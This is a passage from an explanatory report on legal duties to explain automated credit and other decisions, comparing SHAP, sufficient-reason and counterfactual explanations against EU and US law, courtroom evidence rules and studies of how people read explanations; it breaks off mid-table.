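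American courts have been more willing to accept secrecy. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), they treated COMPAS's proprietary nature as sufficient reason not to explain the score when the decision had a separate rationale.

### The German judgments of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases in which people had asked SCHUFA how it calculated their scores. SCHUFA had already sent each of them a list of stored data and a table of the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months, with a risk rating for each type of data. The Higher Regional Court of Dresden had largely sided with the claimants and, in Hubrig's account, had required SCHUFA to disclose its weighting almost regardless of whether a score had harmed anyone.

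SCHUFA won all four appeals, according to Rijo's (2026) report on the written reasons, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. The right to a fuller explanation depends on whether a score was decisive for a contract, so the Federal Court sent the cases back to the Dresden court to examine this for each score. The claimants must also rewrite two parts of their requests that the judges found too vague.

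The reasons are less favourable to SCHUFA than the outcome. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse simply by calling its method a business secret. The judges also named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. Hubrig explains that, under the easier standard, a court presumes the score caused the refusal if the bank refused the contract shortly after SCHUFA sent it the score, so the applicant does not need the bank's internal records.

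Hubrig objects that people now get this explanation only after they have been refused a loan or a flat. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants recourse, because an explanation is most useful before an application, when the applicant can still change something. The judges even questioned whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. People can still check their stored data at any time, because the GDPR gives them a separate right of access to personal data.

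The cases concern letters from 2023. SCHUFA began moving to a new score with twelve criteria in spring 2026, and a new provision on scoring in Germany's data protection act took effect on 20 November 2026. The provision responds to the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, but the industry association Bitkom (2026) complained that a February draft failed to create legal certainty, and objected in particular to a complete ban on using address data.

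### When an explanation is not enough

Explaining a prohibited decision cannot make it lawful. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice the European Data Protection Board published in October 2026. Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and closed accounts permanently if low ratings persisted. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were blocked.

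The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber had violated the prohibition in Article 22 and had failed to inform drivers sufficiently about the automated decisions. A perfect sufficient reason for each suspension might have helped Uber inform drivers, but it would not have helped Uber comply with the prohibition. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and there is no final ruling yet.

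### Newer duties for credit and AI

Since 20 November 2026, EU countries have had to apply the new Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18(8) gives applicants a right to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of how the lender assessed their creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. This right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The GDPR's right applies only if a computer made the decision alone or the lender drew strongly on a computer-generated score.

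Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in making a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the Act's high-risk uses, including credit scoring. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the article's start date, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems.

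The start date may matter little for credit, because Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right, and Górski concludes that the directive takes precedence in credit scoring. The words "to the extent" also allow a narrower reading of this exclusion, in which an applicant could still use Article 86 to ask about anything the directive does not cover, such as the system's role alongside human staff.

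### Specific reasons in the United States

The American duty is older and more concrete. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give refused applicants the specific principal reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful.

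The commentary also accepts two ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose its reasons. For each factor, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average, either among all applicants or among those who passed by a small margin. It then names the factors on which the applicant is furthest below average. In the points version of the credit example, a clean record is worth two points, sufficient income and a guarantor are worth one each, and approval requires three. The refused applicant has no points, so the shortfall on each factor equals the average for that factor.

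| Comparison, with each feature at 50% | Clean record | Sufficient income | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Applicants with exactly three points | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both comparisons rank the past default first. They are simple attributions against a reference population, so they share a weakness of SHAP. The lender could list a missing guarantor as a reason even when the applicant's default alone determined the refusal.

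In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, warned in a circular that lenders must give specific reasons even if their models are too complex for them to understand. It added that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In a second circular in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from a sample form if it was not the actual reason. The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, so the duty remains, but lenders no longer have the agency's official view of how it applies to complex models.

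### Three letters to the refused applicant

Suppose the lender's model refused the applicant without any human involvement, and the lender now has to explain why. A letter based on SHAP could read:

> We refused your application. Across all equally weighted combinations of the three facts we consider, our approval rate is 37.5%. Your past default lowered this by 20.8 percentage points, and your insufficient income and lack of a guarantor lowered it by 8.3 points each, bringing it to zero.

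A letter based on sufficient reasons could read:

> We refused your application for two reasons, each of which was enough on its own. You have a past default, and we refuse everyone who has one. You also have neither sufficient income nor a guarantor, and we refuse everyone in that position.

A letter based on counterfactuals could read:

> We would have approved your application if you had had a clean record and either sufficient income or a guarantor. Changing only one of these facts would not have been enough.

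All three letters describe the model accurately. The table compares them with the legal duties. No court has ruled on letters like these, so the entries are only an interpretation of the legal texts.

| Duty | Attributions | Sufficient reasons | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: the data used and the principles actually applied | Partly, because the scores hide how the facts combine | Yes, for this refusal | Partly, because the applicant has to infer the reasons |
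| CJEU's option: how changed data would have altered the result | No | Only by inference | Yes |
| German Federal Court: how the ratings for each type of data weighed against each other | Partly | No | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive: logic, risks, significance and effects | Some of the logic, no risks | Logic and effect, no risks | Some of the logic and the effect, no risks |
| AI Act: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Main elements only | Main elements only | Main elements, by inference |
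| Regulation B: specific principal reasons | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, because it states no reasons |

The letter based on sufficient reasons best satisfies the principles applied, but only because it gives both reasons. A letter that reported only the default could mislead the applicant about what to change, and might breach Regulation B if the low income or missing guarantor is also a principal reason.

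The German requirement is hard to apply to a rule without weights, such as N ∧ (I ∨ G). SCHUFA has weights to disclose because it rates each type of data and combines the ratings. A neural network also has weights, but not in a sense that an applicant could use. A lender could instead calculate scores based on sufficiency, but these depend on the choice of index, so the lender would need to disclose which index it used and why.

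Sending the second and third letters together would meet most of the requirements in the table. The lender would still have to add that a model made the decision alone, and describe the risks of relying on it, such as its error rate. None of the duties expressly requires the lender to tell applicants that they have no recourse, even when the lender could prove it. A letter could therefore follow the CJEU's suggestion and still list changes that the applicant cannot make.

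The letters also differ in how much they reveal about the model. In this small example, the SHAP scores in the first letter reveal the entire rule, so a lender that chose that letter to protect its trade secret would have disclosed it. The second letter leaves up to eight rules possible, and the third leaves up to four.

### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, translate the articles of the AI Act into properties of explanations and rate ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property. In their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must include only features that influenced the output, omit no relevant ones, stay stable and be short. They treat resistance to deliberate manipulation as a partial requirement and give it half the weight.

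The method's score is the average of three parts: faithfulness, robustness and brevity. For example, Anchors gets 1 out of 5 for stability and 3 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation, so its robustness is

(1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33.

The table gives Article 86 scores for five of the methods, derived from their published ratings. RuleSHAP uses SHAP scores to find if-then rules.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
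|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranks first for the information that providers must give to the companies using their systems (Articles 13 and 14) and for technical documentation (Article 11). In the study, changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 in either direction did not alter the rankings.

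The ratings are a bigger source of uncertainty, and the study did not vary them. ChatGPT proposed the initial ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every one after reviewing the literature. They gave SHAP 5 out of 5 both for including only influential features and for leaving out only irrelevant ones. SHAP's critics would reject both ratings, since in their two-feature model SHAP gives the deciding feature a score of 0 and the irrelevant feature a nonzero score. If SHAP got 3 for both properties, its overall score would fall to 0.67, slightly below that of Anchors.

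DiCE's score of 5 for including only influential features is also weak evidence that people can use its results. In the experiment by Kothari and colleagues, many of those results were impossible to act on. Sovrano and colleagues warn that their scores do not prove compliance and are meaningful only relative to those of the other methods compared.

None of the ten methods proves its explanations. Sufficient reasons would probably do well on faithfulness if the lender reported all of them, but a large model could have far too many to fit in a letter.

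An earlier review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and colleagues, *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), looked beyond the AI Act to data protection, product safety and liability, and the duties of company directors. It found that each area of law requires explanations to have different properties, and that current methods do not fully satisfy any of them. The main gaps were correctness and confidence estimates for explanations. Proofs and error bounds address both, but only for models small enough for proofs to be feasible or for populations one can sample.

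### What financial supervisors expect

Supervisors mainly want to know whether a bank understands and controls its own models, which is a different question from whether a customer can contest a refusal. Citing a 2020 paper by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, Górski writes that explanation methods give only a limited view of how a model reaches its conclusions. He also cites research in which banks tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough, and used explanations mostly to improve them.

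*Managing Explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, notes that common explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggests that supervisors could adapt their rules to accept less explainable models if those models perform better and the bank manages the risks, with tighter limits on models that help determine how much capital the bank must hold. A bank could then satisfy its supervisor through testing and human oversight but still have no adequate explanation to send to an applicant.

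### Does the law need a justification instead?

Górski argues that technical explanations cannot meet the legal duty, however accurate they are, and calls them a "regulatory fiction". He distinguishes how someone arrives at a decision from how they justify it. A judge justifies a decision by setting out the facts, the applicable law and an argument that connects them, not by disclosing which neurons fired during the trial. Górski thinks a lender should justify its decisions in the same way, and that a letter listing feature weights gives the applicant nothing to act on or argue against.

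The three letters support part of this argument. None of them explains why a past default should count against someone, whether its age matters, or why the lender may use it. Under European guidelines on automated decisions, which Górski quotes, companies should explain why they consider each category of data pertinent. No analysis of the model can provide that explanation, because it depends on evidence about borrowers and on what the law allows. The lender would need to show, for instance, that people with past defaults repay less often.

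The best reply is that a justification can be persuasive without being true of the decision. CK received a reasonable-sounding account of equally weighted data, which apparently had little to do with the assessment that led to her being refused the contract. The CJEU responded by requiring an explanation of the principles "actually applied". A judge's written reasons can be reviewed on appeal even if the judge privately had others, but a lender's model will apply its own rule to the next applicant, whatever reasons the lender gives. If the lender cites low income but the model refuses everyone with a default, applicants with a default who raise their income will be refused again.

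Górski's criticism is also much stronger against weights than against sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason such as "We refuse everyone with a past default, and you have one" is already the kind of argument that lawyers use, because it applies a general rule to a fact. An applicant can show that the record is wrong or argue that the lender may not apply the rule. If the applicant challenges the rule, the lender has to defend it, which requires the justification that Górski wants.

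He suggests that large language models could write such justifications from the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to reduce the risk of false statements. A lender with full access to its model could go further and use a solver to check every claim in the letter about how the model decides. The lender would have to support the claims about borrowers and the law in other ways.

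## Using an explanation to challenge a decision or as evidence in court

Suppose the refused applicant receives the letter with both sufficient reasons, and everything in it is true. The applicant still thinks the refusal was a mistake, because they would have repaid the loan. To get the refusal overturned, they have to show that the model's decision was wrong, and the letter proves only how the model reached it.

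### Four ways to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues start from the lender's goal of lending to people who will repay. The lender cannot know in advance who will, so it estimates the probability of repayment from the applicant's features and approves the loan if the estimate is above a threshold. A refusal is wrong about the person if that person would have repaid, and wrong given the features if the true share of people with those features who repay is above the threshold. If the threshold is 50% and 30% of people with the applicant's features repay, refusing all of them is right given the features but wrong about the 30% who would have repaid.

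The other two errors are weaker grounds for a challenge because they may concern someone else.

| What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|
| The decision about this person | Facts the model did not consider, though they rarely settle the matter |
| The decision given this person's features | Wrong input data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| The decision about someone with similar features | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
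| The estimated probability for someone with similar features | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

This framework holds lenders to their own standards. Most disputes end in negotiation, where a lender that wants customers who repay would find it hard to dismiss evidence that an applicant will. The framework does not cover objections to the standards themselves, such as that the threshold is too strict or that the data reflect past discrimination.

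### Why explanations mostly reveal errors nearby

People are supposed to be able to contest a decision by checking its explanation against their intuitions. Using German credit data, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree that refused someone a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight. Asking for more money should not make anyone a better risk, so the tree has probably made a mistake. But the mistake may be approving the larger loan, in which case the refusal was right.

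A simplified version of one of their counterexamples shows that this can happen even when the intuition is correct. Suppose there is one feature x between 0 and 1, the share of people who repay at each value equals x, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The lender's model estimates the probability of repayment as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at x = 0.2, with an estimate of 0.4, but would approve the same person at x = 0.26, with an estimate of 0.52. The applicant objects that two such similar people deserve the same decision. They do, but both should be refused, because only 20% and 26% of such people repay. The error that the counterfactual exposes is the approval at x = 0.26.

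LIME can establish even less. Near x = 0.6, the model's estimate of the share of people who repay falls as x rises, although the true share rises. LIME would correctly report that the estimate falls, but the model's error doesn't change any decisions there, because a perfect model would also approve everyone near 0.6.

Anchors and proved sufficient reasons have the same limitation. The lender in the credit example refuses everyone with a past default. Suppose the applicant discovers that most people with a default, sufficient income and a guarantor repay their loans. The model is then wrong about those people, but this applicant has neither the income nor the guarantor. An applicant could do better with a correct rule that covers their own case, such as "people with these features deserve approval", but that rule contradicts the refusal even without the anchor.

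How much this matters depends on what the applicant is asking for. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, and require only the first for a decision to count as contestable. If a model favors larger loans over smaller ones, a person has good reason to review the file. But this is weak evidence that the individual refusal was wrong, since most models are wrong in some cases.

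Discrimination is an exception, and Freiesleben and colleagues set it aside. If a rejected job applicant can show that the model would have offered an interview to an otherwise identical white applicant, Huang and Grote argue that this alone can justify demanding that the employer revoke the decision. This counterfactual need not be the nearest one. Other cases require more evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill jobs after taking personality tests. A counterfactual about his test score would have helped him only if he also had evidence that his illness had lowered the score and did not affect his work.

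### When equally good models disagree

Because of predictive multiplicity, the lender might have been able to train an equally accurate model that would approve the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if the lender has no reason to prefer its own model, it also has no reason to prefer that model's decision.

Suppose the lender trains 20 such models, and 14 refuse the applicant while 6 approve. If refusal is right given the features, 6 models are wrong. If approval is right, 14 are wrong. The estimated chance that a model trained this way gets the case wrong is therefore at least

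min(14/20, 6/20) = 0.30.

This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The applicant's recorded features are correct.
- The 20 models are random draws from the process that produced the lender's model, using the same data and the same standard of accuracy.
- The lender's own model is also such a draw, and the lender has no good reason to think it better than the rest.
- Nobody selected the models with this applicant in mind.

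The estimate is rough with only 20 models. A 95% confidence interval for the share of models that would approve runs from about 12% to 54%.

The bound of 0.30 describes how unreliable the training process is for this case. It does not show which decision is correct, so it would be a mistake to tell the applicant that the refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The share of models in error is 0.30 if refusal is right, because six models approve, and 0.70 if approval is right. The bound is the smaller of these two figures, so it can never exceed 0.5. It would also be 0.30 if 14 models approved and 6 refused, although the applicant would then have a much better argument. Freiesleben and colleagues count disagreement between models as evidence that can justify a reversal. That is plausible when the lender's model is in the minority, but a split of 14 to 6 in favour of refusal probably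 supports no more than a review.

The reviewer should also look at the models' estimates. If all 20 lie between 45% and 55%, the applicant is a close case. If they range from 10% to 90%, the data provide little information about people like the applicant, and the lender should gather more. The lender has to train models it will never use, and an applicant with only query access cannot train them instead.

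### Wrong data and overlooked facts

An applicant has a simpler argument if the lender used wrong data about them. If the model's decisions are right for the features it is given, and the applicant's true features lead to approval, then the refusal was wrong given those true features. The lender could dispute this only by doubting its own model. To make the argument, the applicant needs proof of the true values and a way to run the model on them.

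Suppose the default on the refused applicant's record belongs to someone else with the same name. Correcting the record would not reverse the refusal, because the applicant would still have neither enough income nor a guarantor. Another applicant with the same false record but enough income would get the loan after the correction. Each applicant could have predicted the result from a letter listing all the sufficient reasons for their refusal, because a correction can reverse a refusal only if it removes every one of those reasons.

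Counterfactuals are an unreliable way to find such errors. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank refuses because of her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that a ratio below a certain level would have secured the mortgage, she may notice that hers is already below it. But she finds the error only if the counterfactual happens to involve the value that is incorrect. It is much easier for the bank to show applicants their data and ask whether it is correct.

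Sometimes the data are correct but leave out something important. A student whose work a model flags as cheating might produce drafts and a version history. In the credit example, suppose the threshold is 50% and only 30% of people with the applicant's three features repay, but 60% do if their default resulted from an illness they have recovered from. The refusal is right given only the three features, but the lender should approve the loan once it considers the illness. Such evidence cannot correct every mistake, since an applicant who will win the lottery and repay the loan cannot show this in advance.

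Freiesleben and colleagues support considering extra facts with a theorem that the best possible model makes no more wrong decisions on average when it has more features. This is true for a threshold of 50% but not for every threshold. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 80%, and 85% of a group would repay. The lender approves everyone, and 15% of its decisions are wrong. An extra fact then splits the group into two halves, in which 100% and 70% would repay. The lender refuses the second half, and 35% of its decisions for the whole group are wrong. The lender may still be better off, because a strict threshold implies that a bad loan costs more than a missed good one. When errors are weighted by those costs, extra facts do not make the best possible model worse on average.

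Applicants also choose which facts to submit and will mostly submit favourable ones. The theorem assumes that the lender has the same extra facts about everyone. A lender that hears about recoveries from illness but never about relapses could make worse decisions. Lenders also rarely have data on how much an unusual fact changes the chance of repayment, so in practice the applicant has to argue the point with a person.

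### Letting people choose the questions

Huang and Grote would let people test a few counterfactuals of their own and give them a case worker to help choose them. The applicant may know facts that the lender doesn't, such as Behm's good reports from earlier jobs, and the case worker knows which facts tend to matter.

The refused applicant, for example, might use three queries to change one fact at a time, get three refusals and conclude that nothing would have helped. A case worker would suggest testing two changes together. Discrimination can also depend on a combination of characteristics. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept an otherwise identical white man. Ruling out discrimination across ten yes-or-no characteristics could require 1,023 queries for one person, one for each combination of changes.

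A limit on queries helps to protect other people's data, but some applicants will miss the evidence they need. Case workers cost money, and people who learn how a model works can try to game it. Huang and Grote leave open how much of this is tolerable. Given their example of Aisha, the cheapest useful step is probably to let everyone check their own data first and save the queries for disputes that remain.

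### Explanations as expert evidence

If the dispute reaches an American federal court, an expert may have to explain the model to a judge or jury. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help decide the case, it rests on sufficient facts or data, its methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges have also considered whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, and whether the field generally accepts it. Some state courts rely mainly on general acceptance.

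The table applies three of these factors to evidence about the lender's model. The entries are an interpretation and do not come from court rulings.

| Evidence | Can others test it? | Error rate | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved sufficient reason | Yes, one counterexample refutes it and a separate program may be able to check the proof | Zero if the proof is valid and describes the right model | Logical proof is well established, but its use to explain models is newer |
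| SHAP chart | The calculation, yes, but a score implies no particular output for another case | Measurable for the calculation, unknown for conclusions about why the model decided | Widely used, but experts dispute what it shows |
| Sampled audit | Yes, with new random cases | A stated bound, such as below 1% with 95% confidence | Random sampling is standard in statistics |

A SHAP chart is the explanation most vulnerable to cross-examination. The opposing lawyer could ask whether a feature with a score of 0 played no part in the decision, and an honest expert would have to say that the feature might have determined it. The lawyer could then ask how the scores would change with another reference population. A chart may still be admissible to support a modest claim, such as that the model's output for this applicant was below the average for a named population and that the scores divide the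 difference among the features in a stated way.

An opposing expert would do better to attack a proof's assumptions, such as which values the other features may take. A proof about a neural network may also cover only small changes to the input. A sampled audit may be the easiest of the three for a judge to assess, because courts are used to samples and confidence levels, but it requires access to the right model and a population relevant to the dispute.

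The evidence must also be relevant to the question before the court. If the applicant alleges that the lender gave a false reason, a proved sufficient reason could settle the matter. None of the three is much help if the parties disagree about whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers experts who rely on a model but does not clearly apply when someone without expertise presents a model's output. For example, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026).

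The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's four requirements to such output. The judiciary published a draft for comment in August 2025. The advisory committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Evidence Rules Agenda Book*, 2026). Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, according to the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). Some thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others replied that prosecutors already present such evidence without experts.

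In May 2026, the advisory committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee that oversees the advisory committee also took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according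 to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

The draft's explanatory note still shows how judges might treat black boxes. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find that the party offering the result has not established its reliability. But that party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and show, for instance with validation studies, that it has a low error rate. Courts should also consider whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether independent evaluators have access to the system. Under this approach, a party could get a model's output admitted without explaining the individual prediction, while even a perfect explanation should not be enough if the model is inaccurate.

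### Two challenges to secret scores

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS score, and the company would not disclose how it calculated the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and criminal records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it required warnings about the scores' limitations and held that judges may not use such scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

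Houston teachers had more success in 2017 with their challenge to the secret formula their school district used to rate them from their pupils' test results. Low ratings could lead to dismissal. A federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to proceed because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores, which could be wrong because of data-entry or programming errors. The parties later settled, so no trial decided the claim.

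Loomis could check the inputs for errors but not the calculation, and the Wisconsin court accepted this partly because the score was only one consideration. A zero-knowledge proof could have shown the Houston teachers, without revealing the formula, that the district had applied it correctly. It would not have shown that the pupils' results were accurate or that the formula measured good teaching.

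### What an expert witness should set out

An expert who explains a model in court should make it possible for the other side to find the weak points. For the refused applicant, the testimony could proceed as follows:

1. State the claim precisely. "The model refuses every applicant whose record shows a past default" is a claim that one approved applicant would refute. "The default was the main reason" is not, unless the expert defines "main".
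2. Describe the access. The expert should name the version of the model, say who supplied it, and explain how they checked that it was the one that made the decision. Rerunning the applicant's data is a useful check, but it isn't enough, because many different models would also refuse this applicant.
3. List the assumptions. For a proof, these include the values each feature can take and any combinations the expert excluded as impossible. For a sample, they include the population and how the expert drew the cases.
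4. Give the error bound. With full access, the expert can report a proof with no exceptions and say whether a separate program checked it. With query access to a model with many features, the expert might fix the claim in advance and draw 3,000 random applicants with a past default. If the model refuses them all, the expert can say with 95% confidence that it approves fewer than 0.1% of such applicants.
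5. Say what the result does not show. It does not show that the default on the record is really the applicant's, that the applicant would have failed to repay, that an equally accurate model would have refused, or that the law allows the lender to use the rule.

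## Explaining a result to people without technical training

Most refused applicants never reach a court or hire an expert, so they have to make sense of the lender's letter themselves. An explanation can help them in four ways, which studies often merge. In the credit example, the differences are:

- Understanding: the applicant can restate that a past default is enough for a refusal.
- Prediction: the applicant can work out that the model would also refuse someone with a default, sufficient income and a guarantor.
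- Error detection: the applicant notices when something is wrong, for instance that the default belongs to someone else.
- Acceptance: the applicant trusts the decision and doesn't challenge it.

An applicant can understand the letter perfectly and still miss an error in it, or accept the refusal without having understood anything.

### What people read into an explanation

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people explanations of predictions about disease risk. About 79% of the participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about what it showed and another about something that could not be determined from it. A counterfactual, for example, showed that changing two features would alter the prediction, but not how important those features were.

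| Explanation | Understood what it showed | Recognised what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of how two features affect the prediction | 85% | about 24% |
| Overall importance of each feature | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model's structure | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the paper's regression coefficients. People most often over-interpreted the two explanations they understood best. Those who did well on the first type of statement did not do significantly better on the other. With feature importance, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one. Asking readers whether they understood a letter is therefore a poor way to test it.

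### Predicting what the model will do

A better test is to ask people what the model would decide in new cases. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) cites a 2018 study by Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed Anchors, in which people predicted a model's decisions more accurately after seeing several explanations based on sufficiency than after seeing additive attributions. The result is encouraging for sufficient reasons, but the participants were students with some training in machine learning, and anchors allow exceptions.

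In four experiments with 731 people, *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI* (Celar, 2023) compared counterfactual and causal explanations of an AI system's decisions about drink-driving and chemical safety. Participants rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but these did not make them any better at predicting the system's decisions.

### Do people grasp "whatever the rest"?

A sufficient reason covers every case that shares the stated facts. No one seems to have directly tested whether lay readers understand this, but researchers have tested how well people judge other formal statements about all possible cases.

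In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory asked 62 people to check rules for a robot team playing capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win. If not, they had to say whether the rules allowed a losing plan or no plan at all. Each person judged 30 cases after receiving instructions and answering practice questions with feedback.

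Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, without considering the others.

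Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English version. Participants more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (rank correlation 0.28), but the 13 who knew the field well were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied misconceptions about a related logic over several years, including among people trained in formal methods. Siu and colleagues reanalysed its data and found a similar difficulty in spotting cases that broke a rule.

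These results are a warning against giving applicants a formal rule and expecting them to check it. They say less about applicants who receive a conclusion that someone else has already proved. A lender could test this by giving readers the sentence "We refuse everyone with a past default, whatever their income and whether or not they have a guarantor" and asking two questions:

1. Would the model approve someone with a default, a high income and a guarantor? The answer is no.
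2. Would it approve this applicant without the default? The sentence alone leaves this open.

Judging by the results of Xuan and colleagues, many readers would probably get the second question wrong.

### How long can a reason be?

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 work for the view that explanations with more than nine features are probably too long. Miller was writing about how many items people can hold in short-term memory, so nine is only a rough guide. By this standard, the shortest proved reasons for additive models of lending data are short enough on average, but those found by the deletion algorithm can be too long. Explanations that fix hundreds of pixels are far too long to read as a list, though a person might still understand them as a picture.

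It is less clear how quickly understanding falls with length. In the capture-the-flag experiment, the rules contained between 17 and 49 symbols, and longer ones were not significantly harder. Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend toward longer rules being harder and think stronger effects may have hidden it. Average accuracy was also already lower than participants would have achieved by always answering "valid", so it had little room to fall.

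### Trained readers make mistakes too

Even data scientists can misread explanations, which is a problem if others rely on them to interpret the results. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, published in 2020, 11 data scientists examined an income model with either SHAP or a readable additive model. The researchers had built six common problems into the task, such as replacing some high earners' ages with 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age. One participant saw this jump and decided that it made sense. On average, participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

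In a survey of 197 data scientists, the same researchers gave some participants charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features looked the most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the others were, but about as confident that the explanations were reasonable. Few people in the study could accurately describe what the charts showed.

More experience may not solve the problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) had 23 data scientists use SHAP to explore data on Titanic passengers and then answer ten questions. The 11 novices got 80.9% right and the 12 experts 74.2%. With so few people and such varied scores, the difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7 despite their mistakes. Naqvi and colleagues observed that novices studied the charts thoroughly,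 whereas experts skimmed them.

Researchers also make such mistakes in published papers. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. In about 42.5% of them, researchers treated the explanations as evidence about the world, for example about which smartphone features customers prefer, when the scores described only a model.

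### When an explanation makes people accept a decision

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. The researchers told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third group no explanation. The table gives average answers on seven-point scales.

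| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
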